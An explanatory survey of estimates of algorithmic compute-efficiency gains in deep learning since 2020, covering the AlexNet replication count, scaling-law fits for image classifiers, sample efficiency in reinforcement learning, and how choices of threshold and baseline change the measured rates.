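# Measured gains in the compute efficiency of deep learning since 2020

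## Training compute, scaling laws and what an efficiency gain means

Training a deep neural network takes a very large number of arithmetic operations. As researchers find better network designs, training methods and data, training a network of the same quality takes fewer operations than it did a year or two before. Since 2020, several groups have tried to measure how fast the number of operations needed is falling.

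*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, OpenAI, 2020) found that matching a well-known 2012 image classifier took 44 times less computation in 2019. For language models, *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the computation needed for a fixed performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025) estimated that it fell 16-fold to 60-fold in a single year for more recent models. The estimates disagree partly because the data are thin and partly because the three papers measure slightly different quantities.

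### Operations, loss and benchmark scores

Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) in a training run, each roughly one addition or multiplication of two numbers. (FLOP per second, which often has nearly the same abbreviation, measures a chip's speed.) For a language model, a rule of thumb is $C \approx 6ND$, where $C$ is training compute, $N$ is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) and $D$ is the number of tokens (the words and word fragments in the training text). A model with one billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens therefore takes about $1.2 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP. Leading models take far more. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, put most of the Claude models that Anthropic released that year below $10^{26}$ FLOP. Published counts usually cover only the final training run; Hernandez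 and Brown, for instance, left out the rest of development.

Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training a language model. At each point in a text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability it gave to the token that came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 1 in 20 would have a loss of $\ln 20$, or about 3.0. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so this model would have a perplexity of 20, the same as if it always spread its probability equally over 20 tokens that included the right one. Some sources call the loss "log-perplexity". Lower values of both loss and perplexity are better.

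Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, describes pretraining as training a compressor, since predicting a text well is mathematically equivalent to storing it compactly. Loss describes the raw pretrained model, as Kaplan points out, and does not depend on the later reinforcement learning that teaches a model to solve science problems, write code and behave as an assistant. A loss value is also hard to interpret without knowing which text it was measured on. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, discuss 13 OpenAI models whose loss the company computed on a fixed, held-out dataset from its own codebase. Those losses can be compared with one another, but not with losses on Wikipedia articles, which supplied much of the data for Ho and colleagues.

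A benchmark score is the share of a fixed set of questions that a model answers correctly. It reflects what people want from a model more closely than loss does, but it is harder to do arithmetic with. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, random guessing scores 25%. The newsletter Understanding AI gives GPT-3's score as 43.9% and GPT-4's as 86.4%, and places the practical ceiling near 93% because around 6.5% of the questions contain errors. A one-point gain can represent more progress at some scores than at others. Hernandez and Brown compare a rise from 94.99% to 99.99% with a rise from 89% to 94%. Both are five points, but the first cuts errors about 500-fold and the second cuts them by slightly less than half.

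### A scaling law in its simplest form

If a developer trains the same kind of network several times, each time with more compute, the loss falls along a fairly smooth curve. A scaling law is a formula for that curve. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) gives the compact version:

$$L(C) \approx E + K C^{-\kappa}$$

$L$ is the loss and $C$ is the training compute. $E$ is the irreducible loss, which no amount of compute can remove because text is never fully predictable. Researchers fit the constants $K$ and $\kappa$ to the training runs, and $\kappa$ sets how quickly the rest of the loss, the reducible part, shrinks as compute grows. If $\kappa = 0.1$, for example, doubling the compute multiplies the reducible part by $2^{-0.1}$, a cut of about 7%. Halving the reducible part takes $2^{10}$ (roughly 1,000) times as much compute.

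Ho and colleagues start from a fuller formula, which separates the size of the model from the size of the dataset:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

With $C \approx 6ND$, and with each budget split in the best way between parameters and data, this reduces to the compact form.

### Horizontal and vertical gaps

Draw two of these curves on one graph, one for an old training recipe and one for a new recipe, with compute on a logarithmic horizontal axis. The gain in algorithmic efficiency is the horizontal distance between them. To find it, pick a loss, read off the compute that each recipe needs to reach it, and divide:

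$$G = \frac{C_{\text{old}}}{C_{\text{new}}} \quad \text{where} \quad L_{\text{old}}(C_{\text{old}}) = L_{\text{new}}(C_{\text{new}})$$

An algorithm is twice as efficient as another if it gets the same result with half the compute. On a plot of loss or score against compute, the vertical distance between the two algorithms' curves is the improvement at equal compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts models tested on different benchmarks onto one capability scale, estimates both the compute saved at equal capability and the capability gained at equal compute.

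A small reduction in loss can correspond to a large gain in compute efficiency. If the two curves share $E$ and $\kappa$ and differ only in $K$, the horizontal gap between them, which is the efficiency gain, is $(K_{\text{old}}/K_{\text{new}})^{1/\kappa}$. With $\kappa = 0.1$, a recipe that reduces the reducible loss by 10% at every scale has an efficiency gain of $(1/0.9)^{10}$, or about 2.9x.

Hernandez and Brown argued for the horizontal measure because accuracy, translation scores, game ratings and loss have units that cannot be converted into one another, whereas a ratio of operations means the same thing for every task. But the measure only works for a level of performance that an earlier system has already reached. A network that does something for the first time may need far less compute than scaled-up versions of its predecessors would have, and the measure leaves out that saving.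 Hernandez and Brown therefore thought their own figure was probably too low.

Measuring a new model's efficiency gain usually requires extending the scaling curve for older algorithms to an amount of compute at which nobody has used them. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example. A company trains its best model of 2025 with $10^{25}$ FLOP, and its best model of 2026 with newer algorithms and $3 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP. The company finds from the 2025 algorithms' scaling curve that matching the 2026 model with those algorithms would have taken $10^{26}$ FLOP. The gain is $10^{26} / (3 \times 10^{25})$, or about 3x.

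Effective compute is physical training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained since a chosen base year. Davidson's 2026 model has an effective compute of $10^{26}$ FLOP in 2025 terms, although its training used less than a third of that. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, by the research group Epoch AI, notes that the concept does not work for distillation, which trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. Distillation takes much less compute to reproduce what the larger model can do, but it does not let a developer whose largest run was $10^{25}$ FLOP reach new capabilities with another run of that size.

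The compute-equivalent gain (CEG) of an innovation is the factor by which training compute would have to grow to give the same improvement without it. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) writes CEG as a function $f(C)$, where the new algorithm with compute $C/f(C)$ performs as well as the old one with compute $C$.

### Fewer operations, cheaper operations, more operations

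An algorithmic gain reduces the number of operations needed to reach a given level of performance, while a hardware gain lowers the price of each operation. Developers can also spend more to buy more operations. Reports on AI progress often confuse these three, which differ enough in size for the confusion to matter.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts growth in hardware price-performance (FLOP per dollar) at about 1.3x a year and growth in algorithmic efficiency at about 3x a year. Together, these imply that the dollar cost of training to a fixed capability falls by a factor of almost 4 each year. The training compute of notable models has grown by about 4.1x a year, according to an estimate that Gundlach and colleagues use. Better hardware accounts for a factor of 1.3, which implies that spending has grown by roughly 3.2x a year. Effective compute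 grows by about 12x a year (4.1 times 3). These combined figures are rough because the rates behind them are averages over different periods and sets of models.

Hernandez and Brown made a similar calculation for 2012 to 2018. The compute used in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold, and they credited algorithms with another 25-fold gain, which together made a 7.5-million-fold rise in effective compute. They called this estimate more speculative than the rest of their work. Moore's law, with a doubling every two years, would account for a factor of about 8 in the 300,000-fold growth. The rest came from higher spending and from running many more chips in parallel.

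The dollar cost of training depends on hardware and prices as well as on the number of operations. In DawnBench, a public contest in cheap and fast training, the cost of reaching a set accuracy on the image dataset ImageNet fell from 2,323 dollars to 12.60 dollars, a factor of 184, in less than a year. Hernandez and Brown found that the operations needed for the same accuracy fell only 10x over four years. Most of the contest's saving must have come from newer chips, cheaper cloud computing and fuller use of the hardware.

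The distinction between algorithms and hardware is not entirely sharp. Lower-precision arithmetic, or code that keeps a chip busier, saves time and electricity without changing the FLOP count, so two runs with the same count can need very different amounts of equipment and power. The savings left out of the FLOP count may be small, though. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, found that savings in FLOP track savings in training time well, with only minor gains from other software improvements.

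### From halving times to yearly factors

Some authors give a halving time, the period in which the compute needed for a fixed performance falls by half, and others give a yearly factor. A halving time of $T$ months is equivalent to a yearly factor of $2^{12/T}$. In the table, the nine-month figure is Erdil and Besiroglu's 2022 estimate for image classifiers, and the last row is the upper end of MIRI's range.

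| Halving time | Fall in one year | Fall in three years | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 months | 1.7x | 4.8x | Hernandez and Brown |
| 9 months | 2.5x | 16x | Erdil and Besiroglu |
| 8 months | 2.8x | 23x | Ho and colleagues |
| 4.6 months | 6x | about 220x | *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* |
| 2 months | about 60x | over 200,000x | MIRI |

Rounding can make the same result appear as different figures. Ho and colleagues' central estimate is a halving time of 8.4 months, or 2.7x a year, which later writers usually quote as 3x. A few papers instead use a continuous growth rate, the natural logarithm of the yearly factor. For example, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives the nine-month halving time as 0.92 per year.

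Converting an efficiency gain measured over a short interval into a yearly rate can produce nonsense. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used around a fifth of the training compute. Epoch AI points out that this pair alone implies an efficiency gain of $5^{12}$, or about 240 million-fold, per year.

### The choices behind an estimate

*The Closing Window* (2026) lists published rates of efficiency gain for language models ranging from 3x to 60x a year. Comparing two of these rates requires checking what was held fixed when each was measured.

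The rate of efficiency gain depends considerably on the task. Hernandez and Brown found that efficiency doubled every 16 months in image classification and every 6 months in their longer comparison for machine translation. The performance level made little difference in their ImageNet data, where a more demanding accuracy target gave a doubling time of 17 months. This may not hold elsewhere, because it depends on whether the old and new scaling curves are parallel.

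Suppose that they do not, and that the new recipe has a larger exponent. Setting the two losses equal, with the same $E$, gives

$$G(C) = \left(\frac{K_{\text{old}}}{K_{\text{new}}}\right)^{1/\kappa_{\text{old}}} C^{\,\kappa_{\text{new}}/\kappa_{\text{old}} - 1}$$

where $C$ is the compute that the new recipe uses. The gain now grows with compute. If the exponent rises from 0.10 to 0.11, a gain of 2x at $10^{20}$ FLOP becomes about 6x at $10^{25}$ FLOP, with no further discovery in between. An innovation whose gain changes with compute in this way is scale-dependent, and its value has to come with a compute scale attached. In Davidson's invented example, the company could instead train its 2026 algorithms with the 2025 budget of $10^{25}$ FLOP and find that the older algorithms would have needed $2.5 \times 10^{25}$ to match them. The gain would be 2.5x, where the first method gave a little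 over 3x. The baseline matters too: Gundlach and colleagues show that, with scale-dependent innovations, progress can look exponential against one reference algorithm and be zero against another.

Estimates also differ in which models they include. Ho and colleagues fitted a statistical model to 231 language models, regardless of how efficiently they used compute. MIRI fitted a line only to models that reached a capability level with less training compute than any earlier model. MIRI's figure measures catch-up progress, the fall in the compute needed to repeat what an earlier model could do. Distilled models can make this fall look very steep, since the usual count omits the compute used for the larger model they learned from.

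Estimates of efficiency gains differ in whether they include gains from better training data. When Gundlach held the data and the model size fixed, algorithmic progress came to only about 1.6x a year. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, let the training data vary and attributed more of the gain to data than to the models. They could not compare the models by loss, because the models had trained on different text, so they used benchmark scores, which are noisier. Epoch AI prefers to call the combined gain from algorithms and data "software progress", since "algorithmic progress" suggests that all of it came from algorithms.

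The remaining choice is whether to count post-training, which is everything done to a model after pretraining. Ho and colleagues exclude it and MIRI includes it. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes improvements as coming increasingly from post-training techniques, including letting models use more computing power while they generate an answer, so excluding post-training leaves out more than it once did. Including it properly is also hard, because developers publish very little about how much compute their post-training takes.

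## The 2020 count of compute needed to match AlexNet

The most direct way to measure an efficiency gain is to pick a past result and count the operations that later networks need to match it. Hernandez and Brown chose the result of AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier that started the current wave of interest in neural networks. AlexNet was trained to sort photographs into the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million labelled training images. The target was a top-5 accuracy of 79.1%, meaning that the correct label was among the network's five highest-ranked labels for 79.1% of new photographs.

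That figure comes from a modern copy of AlexNet. The original paper reported 83.0%. Part of the gap may be due to scoring, because Hernandez and Brown used a single central crop of each photograph and not all of the original papers did. The lower figure makes the target easier to reach, but the target is the same for every later network.

### Counting the operations

Hernandez and Brown retrained AlexNet and 14 later networks from open-source code, and got the figures for a fifteenth, EfficientNet, from its developers. They calculated the compute for each network as a product:

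$$C = \text{FLOP per image} \times \text{images per epoch} \times \text{epochs}$$

A software library counted the operations per image. Epochs, or passes through the training images, were counted until the network first matched AlexNet's accuracy.

AlexNet takes 0.77 billion operations per image and needed 90 epochs, so the product is about $8.9 \times 10^{16}$. The totals in the paper are three times the product, the usual allowance for the backward pass, the part of training that works out how to adjust each parameter. AlexNet's total is therefore $2.7 \times 10^{17}$ FLOP. EfficientNet-b0 takes 0.39 billion operations per image and needed only 4 epochs, for a total of $6.0 \times 10^{15}$ FLOP, 44 times less.

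The trend uses only the networks that needed the least compute to match AlexNet when they came out. The table combines Hernandez and Brown's counts with the dates OpenAI posted with the paper.

| Network | Date | Billion operations per image | Epochs | Total ($10^{15}$ FLOP) | Gain over AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | June 2012 | 0.77 | 90 | 266 | 1x |
| GoogLeNet | September 2014 | 2.00 | 8 | 61 | 4.3x |
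| MobileNet | April 2017 | 0.57 | 11 | 24 | 11x |
| ShuffleNet | July 2017 | 0.14 | 24 | 13 | 21x |
| ShuffleNet v2 | June 2018 | 0.14 | 20 | 11 | 25x |
| EfficientNet-b0 | May 2019 | 0.39 | 4 | 6 | 44x |

The networks reduced training compute in different ways. GoogLeNet used 2.6 times as many operations per image as AlexNet but needed 8 epochs of training instead of 90. ShuffleNet needed three times as many epochs as GoogLeNet but used less compute in total, because each pass took very few operations.

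Some famous networks are missing from the table because they were not efficient at this task. VGG-11 ended up more accurate than AlexNet but took 38% more compute to reach AlexNet's accuracy. ResNet-50, which was more accurate still, took about twice as much compute as the older GoogLeNet to do so.

Hernandez and Brown credit the 44-fold saving mainly to sparser connections, batch normalization (which rescales the signals inside a network), residual connections (shortcuts that skip layers), automated search for good designs, and better choices of network size. Batch normalization's developers reported a 14-fold saving on a harder ImageNet target, and shrinking a ResNet to suit AlexNet's accuracy cut compute by a factor of 2.1. But Hernandez and Brown did not systematically remove the features one at a time, and they warn that such gains may not combine in a simple way.

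The total is sensitive to the training schedule. The standard schedule cuts the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) tenfold after 30 epochs, and many networks matched AlexNet at epoch 31. Hernandez and Brown smoothed the schedule for every network except AlexNet, which often raised the measured efficiency by a factor of 2 to 4 with no meaningful change in final accuracy. More tuning could have raised the later networks' efficiency further, since their designers had aimed for the best final accuracy rather than for reaching 79.1% quickly.

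The measured gain also depends on when AlexNet's training stopped. AlexNet had reached 78.8% accuracy by epoch 62 and gained 0.3 points over the other 28 epochs. If its developers had stopped at epoch 62, the measured gain would have been 30x.

### From 44x to a doubling time

A 44-fold gain over seven years (84 months) is $\log_2 44 \approx 5.5$ doublings, or one about every 15.4 months. Fitting a straight line to the logarithms of all six records gives 15.7 months, close to the 16 months that Hernandez and Brown report. The doubling time depends on the logarithm of the gain, so an error in the gain changes it proportionally less. A 30-fold gain would still mean a doubling every 17 months.

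Over the same seven years, Moore's law with a doubling every two years gives a gain of $2^{3.5}$, or about 11x. The 44x doesn't include this gain, so the two factors multiply. If the price of an operation had followed Moore's law, the cost of matching AlexNet would have fallen by a factor of $44 \times 11$, or nearly 500.

OpenAI meant to keep the count going through *Algorithmic Efficiency SOTA Submissions*, a public list to which anyone could submit a more efficient model ("SOTA" stands for state of the art). Its rules for image classification allow only ImageNet as training data, so new data could not produce a gain. The latest entry is still EfficientNet, and OpenAI last updated the list on 1 June 2020.

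### Translation, Go and Dota 2

Hernandez and Brown made five other comparisons, each between only two systems.

| Task | Earlier system | Later system | Gain | Span | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 92.9% top-5 | ResNet-50 | EfficientNet-b1 | 10x | 4 years | 17 months |
| English–French translation | Seq2Seq | Transformer (base) | 61x | 3 years | 6 months |
| English–French translation | GNMT | Transformer (big) | 9x | 1 year | 4 months |
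| Go | AlphaGo Zero | AlphaZero | 8x | 1 year | 4 months |
| Dota 2 | OpenAI Five | OpenAI Five Rerun | 5x | 2 months | 25 days |

The translation figures come from published compute estimates and from learning curves. Seq2Seq, a 2014 translation system, used about $4.0 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP. The smaller version of the transformer, the design on which today's language models build, used $3.3 \times 10^{18}$ FLOP in 2017 and matched Seq2Seq about a fifth of the way through its training:

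$$\frac{4.0 \times 10^{19}}{0.20 \times 3.3 \times 10^{18}} \approx 61$$

GNMT, a Google translation system from 2016, scored higher. The larger transformer matched that score after 68% of its own training, a 9x gain in compute efficiency.

These gains are less precise than they look, because estimates of an old system's compute can easily differ by a factor of two. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, an earlier analysis that supplied the Seq2Seq figure, estimated AlexNet's compute at 5.8 teraflop/s-days (one teraflop/s-day is $8.64 \times 10^{16}$ operations). It based this estimate on the days of training on two graphics chips and an assumed 33% utilization. Hernandez and Brown counted the operations directly and got 3.1 teraflop/s-days.

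AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero are Go programs from DeepMind. AlphaZero's full training run used 4.4 times less compute than AlphaGo Zero's. It matched the older program after 390,000 of its 700,000 training steps, so it needed about 8 times less compute to reach the same level.

OpenAI Five beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2. Its developers trained it for ten months while they repeatedly altered the network and the game's publisher changed the rules about every two weeks. The rerun trained the final design from scratch on the final version of the game. Much of the 5x saving may therefore come from knowing the design in advance and training on a game whose rules didn't change.

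The short spans turn these gains into extreme yearly rates, just as with Grok 4 and GPT-5. A fivefold gain in two months, compounded for a year, is $5^6$, or more than 15,000x. OpenAI's post gives the gap between the two Dota systems as three months, which reduces the yearly factor to $5^4$, or 625x. Progress is also uneven. In the AlexNet series, the step from MobileNet to ShuffleNet took eleven weeks and on its own would give a doubling time of under three months. The step before it took 31 months and would give a doubling time of 23 months. The seven-year series averages over fast and slow periods, while a pair of systems picked because the second was a big improvement covers only a fast one. Hernandez and Brown put the Go and Dota figures in a separate regime because each gain was mostly the work of one research group over a short time.

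### Sample efficiency in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a program learns from rewards by trial and error, and trials in the physical world may cost more than the computation. *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency* (Dorner, 2021) used the fixed-threshold method but counted samples instead of operations. A sample is one step of experience, such as a frame of a video game. If an algorithm needs $S$ samples to reach a given score, its sample efficiency is $1/S$.

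Dorner read the sample counts off learning curves in published papers, without retraining any models. The doubling times were 10 to 18 months on 57 Atari games. On simulated movement tasks, they were 5 to 24 months when the program received the exact state of the simulation and 4 to 9 months when it worked from images. Dorner fitted the trend to the best result available at the date of each paper, including papers that set no record, so that periods of stagnation would lower the estimated rate of progress.

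These figures resemble Hernandez and Brown's, but they measure savings in samples rather than compute. Many of the improvements come from reusing each sample for several updates, which takes extra computation. In one retuned Atari program, compute per sample rose 32-fold. With that increase, training on a tenth as many samples would take about three times as much compute in total.

A trend can also appear because researchers start optimizing for the measure. Researchers made Rainbow, an Atari algorithm from 2017, more than ten times as sample-efficient when samples were scarce, just by choosing its settings for that purpose. Dorner could not retune the older algorithms in the same way, so part of the measured progress may come from a change in researchers' goals. The rates also cannot last, because the fitted curve for one simulated walking task implies that a program will learn to walk from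 a single sample within six and a half years.

### What a fixed threshold leaves out

The choice of threshold can change the answer a lot. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* argues that an easy target makes algorithms look unimportant, because a little extra compute would have brought the older networks up to it. A hard target has the opposite effect, since an old network might need an almost unlimited amount of compute to get there. On Epoch AI's statistical model of image classifiers, the estimated pace can vary about tenfold with the threshold. (The nine-month estimate for image classifiers comes from the same model, and its 95% interval of 4 to 25 months includes Hernandez and Brown's 16.)

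Hernandez and Brown's check at ResNet-50's accuracy, which gave a 17-month doubling time, is weak evidence that the accuracy threshold does not matter. A tenfold gain over four years is a doubling every 14 or 15 months, not 17. OpenAI's compute figures for the two networks, 17 and 0.75 teraflop/s-days, have a ratio of about 23, which would imply a doubling time of 11 months. Dorner's doubling times for Atari also varied with the baseline, from 10 to 18 months, although the 18-month figure is based on a record that changed only once in three years.

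A fixed threshold misses the compute that better algorithms save when they achieve something for the first time, and that saving could be very large. Hernandez and Brown suggest that scaling up DQN, a 2013 program that learned Atari games, until it played Go as well as the first AlphaGo might have taken 1,000 times as much compute as AlphaGo used, or more. Nobody ran that experiment, so the number is a guess, but if it is even roughly right, 44x greatly understates the progress in algorithms.

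Readers also argued that the bias could run the other way. One commenter on *The Colliding Exponentials of AI*, a forum post that extrapolated the 16-month rate to 2030, argued that a solved task is much easier to solve again. In the extreme case, one can match AlexNet without any training by copying its parameters. Another commenter distinguished using less compute to do known things from using less compute to explore new things, and guessed that the gains so far were split about evenly between the two. If so, the 16-month rate overstates how much easier it has become to reach new capabilities. The AlexNet data don't show which view is right, because every network in the series was repeating an old result.

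Leaving out development compute matters most for EfficientNet, the last point in the series. Its developers found the design by automated search, which involves training many candidate networks, and the 44x figure includes none of that compute. The measure also leaves out some savings, such as the compute saved when a network trains well under a wide range of settings and so needs fewer failed attempts.

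ImageNet is also an unusually favourable case, because researchers spent years intensively tuning networks on the same photographs. Hernandez and Brown deliberately chose tasks with heavy investment and widely recognized progress, and they expected similar rates only on tasks of that kind. They thought the same techniques might bring only small gains on other tasks, such as some kinds of reasoning. They had few data points even for the tasks they chose, and they declined to say whether the trend would continue.

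Gwern (2020), a pseudonymous writer on AI, was not surprised by the result. *May 2020 News* argues that the first prototype is never the best one, and that with enough time and compute people work out how they should have built it. On this reading, the 44x reduction in compute measures a "hardware overhang", meaning that the computers of 2012 could have trained far better networks if anyone had known how.

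Gwern pointed to linear programming, a much older branch of optimization, as a precedent. Hernandez and Brown had looked at a closely related case, commercial software for mixed-integer problems, in which some of the unknowns must be whole numbers. On fixed hardware, that software doubled in speed about every 13 months for 21 years. The head of a company that sells such software designed the benchmark, so he had a reason to want a large number. Still, the benchmark covered 1,892 problems, a far broader base than the AlexNet count, which used one accuracy level on one set of photographs.

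## Separating algorithms from scale in image classification

Measuring progress at a fixed accuracy threshold uses only the few networks that set a record at that level. The alternative is to fit one formula to many published networks of different dates, sizes and accuracies. If a 2018 network is more accurate than a 2014 network that used the same compute and the same number of training images, the difference counts as algorithmic progress.

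*The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues, 2020) used a simple method to separate algorithmic progress from compute on ImageNet. Compute alone explained 43% of the variance in performance, and adding the date explained another 12%. The paper estimated that three years of better algorithms were equivalent to 10 times as much compute, which means the compute needed for a given performance halved every $36/\log_2 10$, or about 11, months. But it measured compute as the operations in a single pass through the network, which ignores how long each network was trained.

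### Adding calendar time to a scaling law

In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) extended this collection and used training compute instead. Their dataset has 124 models tested on ImageNet, with at most three from any paper. Few papers report training compute, so they estimated it from the network's design, the number of images and the number of epochs. They left out re-implementations of old networks. They also left out networks found by automated search, which probably scale differently. This would exclude EfficientNet, the network behind the 44x figure.

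Their formula predicts top-1 accuracy $P$, the share of test photographs for which the network's first choice is correct:

$$P = \sigma(C) \times \sigma(D), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

$$C = \alpha_1 + \alpha_{\text{year}}\, t + \alpha_{\text{compute}} \ln(\text{compute})$$

$$D = \beta_1 + \beta_{\text{year}}\, t + \beta_{\text{data}} \ln(\text{images})$$

Here $t$ is the number of years since 2012, and compute and images are measured as multiples of what AlexNet used. $C$ is effective compute and $D$ is effective data, both on a logarithmic scale. The function $\sigma$ turns each into a fraction between 0 and 1. Because the two fractions are multiplied, a shortage of either compute or data limits accuracy.

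This is close to an ordinary scaling law. When $C$ and $D$ are large, the error rate $1-P$ is approximately $e^{-C} + e^{-D}$, and the first term can be written as

$$e^{-C} = e^{-\alpha_1 - \alpha_{\text{year}} t} \times \text{compute}^{-\alpha_{\text{compute}}}$$

The first term is a power law in compute, multiplied by a factor that shrinks every year. The second term has the same form, with data in place of compute. Scaling laws for language models usually use the number of parameters instead of compute, but Erdil and Besiroglu got a better fit with compute.

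### From a time coefficient to a halving time

To find how much less compute a later network needs, hold $C$ fixed. Each passing year adds $\alpha_{\text{year}}$ to $C$, so $\ln(\text{compute})$ can fall by $\alpha_{\text{year}}/\alpha_{\text{compute}}$ without changing the total. Halving the compute means reducing its logarithm by $\ln 2$, which takes

$$T = \ln 2 \times \frac{\alpha_{\text{compute}}}{\alpha_{\text{year}}} \text{ years}$$

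The fitted values are $\alpha_1 = 0.889$, $\alpha_{\text{year}} = 0.159$, $\alpha_{\text{compute}} = 0.154$ and $\beta_1 = 1.783$. For a 2012 network with AlexNet's compute and data, the predicted accuracy is $\sigma(0.889) \times \sigma(1.783) = 0.71 \times 0.86$, or 61%. AlexNet's actual accuracy was about 63%. By 2015, the time term adds $3 \times 0.159 = 0.477$ to $C$, so a 2015 network can match the 2012 network's $C$ with $e^{0.477/0.154} \approx 22$ times less compute. The compute required therefore halves every 8.1 months.

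The published halving time is slightly longer. Erdil and Besiroglu refitted the formula to many random resamples of their dataset and got an average of 8.95 months, with a 95% interval of 3.55 to 25.40 months. The ends of that interval correspond to yearly gains of about 10x and 1.4x, which compound over ten years to 15 billion-fold and 26-fold. They also describe effective compute as growing by 100.96% a year. This is a continuous growth rate, so effective compute grows by a factor of $e^{1.01}$, or about 2.7x, each year rather than doubling.

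The interval is wide because different sets of coefficients fit the data almost equally well. Depending on the version of the formula, 2% to 5% of the resamples gave a fit far from the main one. Erdil and Besiroglu also had to add a mild assumption that the coefficients are close to zero, because without it the data coefficients took unrealistic values in about 5% of resamples.

### Nine months or sixteen

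Erdil and Besiroglu give two reasons why their figure is shorter than Hernandez and Brown's 16 months. One is that AlexNet's accuracy is an easy target. They used their fitted model to estimate the halving time at several fixed targets:

| Top-1 accuracy target | Halving time |
|---|---|
| 60% | 7.7 months |
| 70% | 7.5 months |
| 80% | 6.7 months |
| 84% | 5.4 months |
| 88% | 0.7 months |

The sharp fall in the halving time at 88% accuracy probably comes from the data term. The predicted accuracy of a 2012 network trained only on ImageNet's images could not exceed $\sigma(1.783)$, or 86%, however much compute it used. Near that ceiling, using data slightly better saves an enormous amount of compute. But the halving time is still under eight months at 60%, which is close to AlexNet's accuracy, so an easy target explains little of the gap between nine months and 16.

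The other explanation is that Hernandez and Brown retrained old networks with modern software libraries, which may have given those networks some of the later improvements. This explanation is also weak, because they counted operations, and faster libraries mostly leave that count unchanged.

Scale is a better candidate explanation. Erdil and Besiroglu took each network at the size its designers chose, and some designs work well only when they are large. They cite an experiment by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, in which a miniature vision transformer (a transformer that treats patches of an image like words) did badly with the compute of a 1989 network. Counting the compute needed to match AlexNet would miss gains that appear only in large networks. There may also be no real difference to explain, since 16 months is well inside Erdil and Besiroglu's interval.

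### Dividing the credit

A halving time does not show how much of the improvement in accuracy came from algorithms and how much from larger training runs. The fitted formula can answer this, but the answer depends on the order in which one adds the factors. Take AlexNet, and suppose that four years of better algorithms and 20 times as much compute arrive together, with the same training images. The predicted accuracies are:

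- 60.7% for AlexNet itself
- 68.0% with only the extra compute
- 71.1% with only the better algorithms
- 76.1% with both

If compute is added first, it contributes 7.3 points and algorithms contribute 8.1, compared with 5.0 for compute and 10.4 for algorithms if algorithms are added first. The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint gain, averages each factor's contribution over every possible order. Here it gives about 9.2 points to algorithms and 6.2 to compute, a split of 60% to 40%. With data as a third factor, there are six orders to average.

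Erdil and Besiroglu did this for pairs of well-known networks.

| Networks compared | Algorithms | Compute | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet to ResNet-50 | 65% | 35% | no change |
| AlexNet to ResNeXt-101 | 71% | 29% | no change |
| AlexNet to BiT-L | 41% | 47% | 12% |
| AlexNet to ViT-e | 42% | 44% | 15% |
| ResNeXt-101 to BiT-L | 25% | 50% | 25% |

Epoch AI summarizes the results as roughly 45% compute, 45% algorithms and 10% data. Erdil later gave the split as 40% algorithms and 60% compute and data together, in *Efficiency and resource use scaling parity*. These shares depend on how much developers scaled up compute and data between the two networks. If everyone had kept to AlexNet's compute and data, algorithms would account for all of the improvement, even with the same halving time.

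Erdil noticed a similar even split in other fields. In computer chess, the program Stockfish 8 could have reached a rating of about 3000 on 1997 hardware, while the software of the time reached about 2500. On 2015 hardware, Stockfish 8 reached about 3400. Upgrading the software first and then the hardware therefore attributes 500 points to software and 400 to hardware. Calculating the split in the opposite order would require a rating for the 1997 software on 2015 hardware. Erdil tentatively explains the pattern by suggesting that people shift effort toward whatever brings the largest gain, so each factor contributes in proportion to the returns on investing in it. An even split would then mean that the returns are similar.

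### Compute-augmenting and data-augmenting progress

An algorithmic improvement is compute-augmenting ($\alpha_{\text{year}}$ in the formula) if it has the same effect as extra compute, and data-augmenting ($\beta_{\text{year}}$) if it has the same effect as extra training images. The nine-month figure covers only compute-augmenting progress.

The estimated data-augmenting progress is equivalent to having about 1.5 times as many images each year, but the interval for this estimate includes zero. Erdil and Besiroglu attributed 80% to 92% of the gains from algorithms to compute-augmenting progress, depending on the pair of networks, and the rest to data-augmenting progress. Epoch AI's summary gives the compute-augmenting share as over 75%.

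The data side of this comparison is weak. In Epoch AI's discussion of the paper with readers, one author pointed out that more than half of the models trained on the same images. Most of the others first trained on a larger collection and then fine-tuned on ImageNet. The formula treats this as equivalent to having more ImageNet photographs, although the two are different. With so little variation in data, the low estimate for data-augmenting progress may reflect the dataset more than the algorithms.

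### What the time trend absorbs

The formula uses the same $\alpha_{\text{year}}$ for every year from 2012 on. Erdil and Besiroglu would have preferred a separate value for each year, but they had too few models, and most were from the later years. They warn that their result does not show that progress was steady.

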